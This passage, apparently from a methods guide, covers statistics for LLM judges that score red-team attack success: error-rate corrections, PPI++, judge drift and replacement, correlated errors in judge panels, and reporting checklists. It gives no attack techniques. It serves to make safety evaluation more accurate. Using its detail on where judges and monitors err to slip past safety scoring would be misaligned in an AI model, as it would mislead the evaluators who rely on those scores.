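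The error rates are themselves estimates. With n attempts, m₀ labelled failures and m₁ labelled successes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR) / m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

For 1,000 attempts and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% margin in the address example is ±9.1 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. About 85% of the variance comes from the FPR, because most attempts fail. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend unequal numbers of labels, with

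m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1 / observed − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR))

Here that means about 162 failures and 38 successes.

The shop might do better to spend its 200 labels on a random sample of the new attempts and simply count the successes. It can also combine that count with the judge's verdicts, using a method called PPI++:

p = H + λ(A − S)

H is the success rate people find in the sample, S is the rate the judge finds in the same sample, and A is the judge's rate over all attempts. The weight λ shrinks towards zero for a poor judge. If H is 10%, S is 24% and A is 22.5%, with λ at about 0.39, the estimate is 9.4%.

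| Use of 200 human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction, with 100 failures and 100 successes | ±9.1 points |
| Correction, with 162 failures and 38 successes | ±7.6 points |
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±4.2 points |
| Human labels combined with the judge (PPI++) | ±3.6 points |

The correction lets the shop reuse its labels for later evaluations, but only while the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge must also be accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. In tests by Lee and colleagues, none of seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

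If the TPR equals the FPR, the judge is useless and the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, the formula magnifies small errors. Fiedler's judge with a TPR − FPR of 0.094 would turn a one-point error in the observed rate into an error of nearly 11 points in the corrected rate. Corrected rates can also be negative. For example, an observed rate of 4% with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 90% gives −1.2%. This is normal for a well-defended target. It means the data can't distinguish the rate from zero, so the evaluator should report the upper end of the interval.

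Three-valued scores need a table of error rates, M, whose entries give the probability that the judge assigns each score to responses that people scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Then

observed shares = M × true shares

and inverting M gives the true shares. This takes six error rates instead of two, and partial successes may be too rare to estimate theirs. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-level scale on which 250 of 1,000 items belonged in one middle level. The judge put 312 there and the correction brought that down to 265, but the corrected figure varied about five times as much between simulations. They suggest merging rare levels first.

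### Reusing error rates across targets

Reusing error rates is most harmful when comparing models. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large was barely better than guessing at judging Gemma 3 12B's answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
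| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion look more certain. Only PPI++ named the right winner, and it tripled the size of the lead.

Fiedler recommends comparing TPR − FPR for the two target models before sharing error rates between them. A large difference is a good reason not to share, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the difference was within the margin of error and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead.

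### Recalibrating the judge's prompt

Evaluators can also use new labels to revise the judge's prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues built PromptOps to do this repeatedly. One component determines when to revise, another picks a revision method, a third selects labelled cases, and the last writes and tests new prompts. They tried it on German and English online-shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for problems such as toxicity. Each stream of conversations had 500 turns, and they abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214.

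The table shows how much lower the judge's average error was with the revised prompt than with the original, on one of three kinds of stream. A negative figure means the revised prompt did worse.

| Judge and revision method | Just before the shift | Just after | Final turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten rubric | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten prompt plus examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
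| Gemma 4, rewritten rubric | 59.2% | −11.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4, selected examples only | 39.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Rewriting the rubric gave large gains, but they disappeared at the shift. The new rubrics may have become too specialised to the earlier cases, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Selecting examples gave smaller gains at first but was much steadier. Revising sooner also helped. Rewriting GPT's rubric whenever the error over 20 recent turns reached 0.4 gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on a fixed schedule.

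These results are optimistic because the system received a human score immediately after every turn. They also come from one dataset, with three runs per condition. In red teaming, the shop would have to check each revision as it would any other rubric edit, and rescore its old transcripts before comparing success rates. Frequent recalibration therefore suits live monitoring better than a benchmark.

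### Moving to a new judge

When a provider retires a version, the evaluator should run the old and new judges side by side on the anchor set and on recent transcripts before switching. A newer release isn't necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax's models, from M2 to M2.7, and found no significant gain in accuracy in any of nine comparisons. Among Qwen3 judges of different sizes, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust improvement. The best judge also varied by dataset.

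Equal accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable either, because they can get different cases wrong. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes research on "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. These can occur even when average performance improves. As with a rubric edit, the evaluator should count the changed verdicts separately for each attack.

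### Panels of judges

Averaging the scores of a panel of judges removes errors that point in different directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested every possible group of three judge designs with different models and found that averaging reduced bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity compared with a single judge. A fourth and fifth judge added little. The reduction was generally smaller when the three designs differed only in prompt detail or scale, so most of the benefit came from using different models.

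Asking one model several times helps much less. When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3 1.7B vote on each item one, three or five times, its accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%, respectively. Its errors on repeated votes had a correlation of at least 0.94.

Different models share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

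effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 67.5% for the average member and 71.8% for the best one. Kohli estimates that it would have reached about 94% if the errors had been independent. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, perhaps because the reasoning led to the same mistakes.

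People disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Judges' errors might be less correlated on a narrow question about an address, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found strongly shared mistakes when it audited red-team judges.

Kohli found that established methods for combining the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *CARE* (2026) tries to model influences shared by all the judges, such as a response's length or formality. Kohli expects such methods to meet the same limit but didn't test them.

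One lenient judge can also inflate a panel's average. In Keeman and Keeman's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7% of the responses to people in crisis as failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini scored these responses 1.89 points higher than a psychologist did. In an equally weighted panel of three judges, that difference alone would raise the average by 0.63 points. The comparison used only one psychologist, who had helped design the test, so the exact size of the bias is uncertain.

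Panels dilute drift in the same way. If one of three judges starts to flag failures 10 percentage points more often, the panel's average rises by only 3.3 points, which is less harmful but harder to notice. Adding hosted judges also increases the chance of a silent update. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, about 15% of the models showed a suspected change in roughly four months. At that rate, a panel of three would have a 39% chance of at least one such change over the same period, if changes are independent. The evaluator should therefore track each judge's anchor scores separately.

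### What evaluators should disclose

Failing to record unreadable verdicts can make a gain in accuracy impossible to interpret. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. But their software counted unreadable first verdicts as votes for response A and didn't record how many there were, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

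Yang and colleagues and Fiedler both propose reporting checklists. Adapted to red teaming, they suggest disclosing:

- The judge's exact version, the dates it ran, its full prompt and settings, and the number of unreadable outputs and how the software counted them.
- The observed and corrected success rates, the correction method and a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates.
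- The TPR and FPR with their own intervals, the number of human labels, and the attacks and targets those labels came from.
- Whether different targets share the same error rates and, if so, how much TPR − FPR differs between them.
- The anchor scores at the start and end of the evaluation.
- For a panel, each member's results and the correlation between their errors.

Fiedler adds that evaluators should weaken their claims when these figures look bad, instead of choosing the correction that gives the most convenient answer. With a corrected rate of 10% and an interval from 1% to 19%, the shop can say that most attempts to get the address fail, but not that a new assistant with a corrected rate of 7% and a similarly wide interval is safer.
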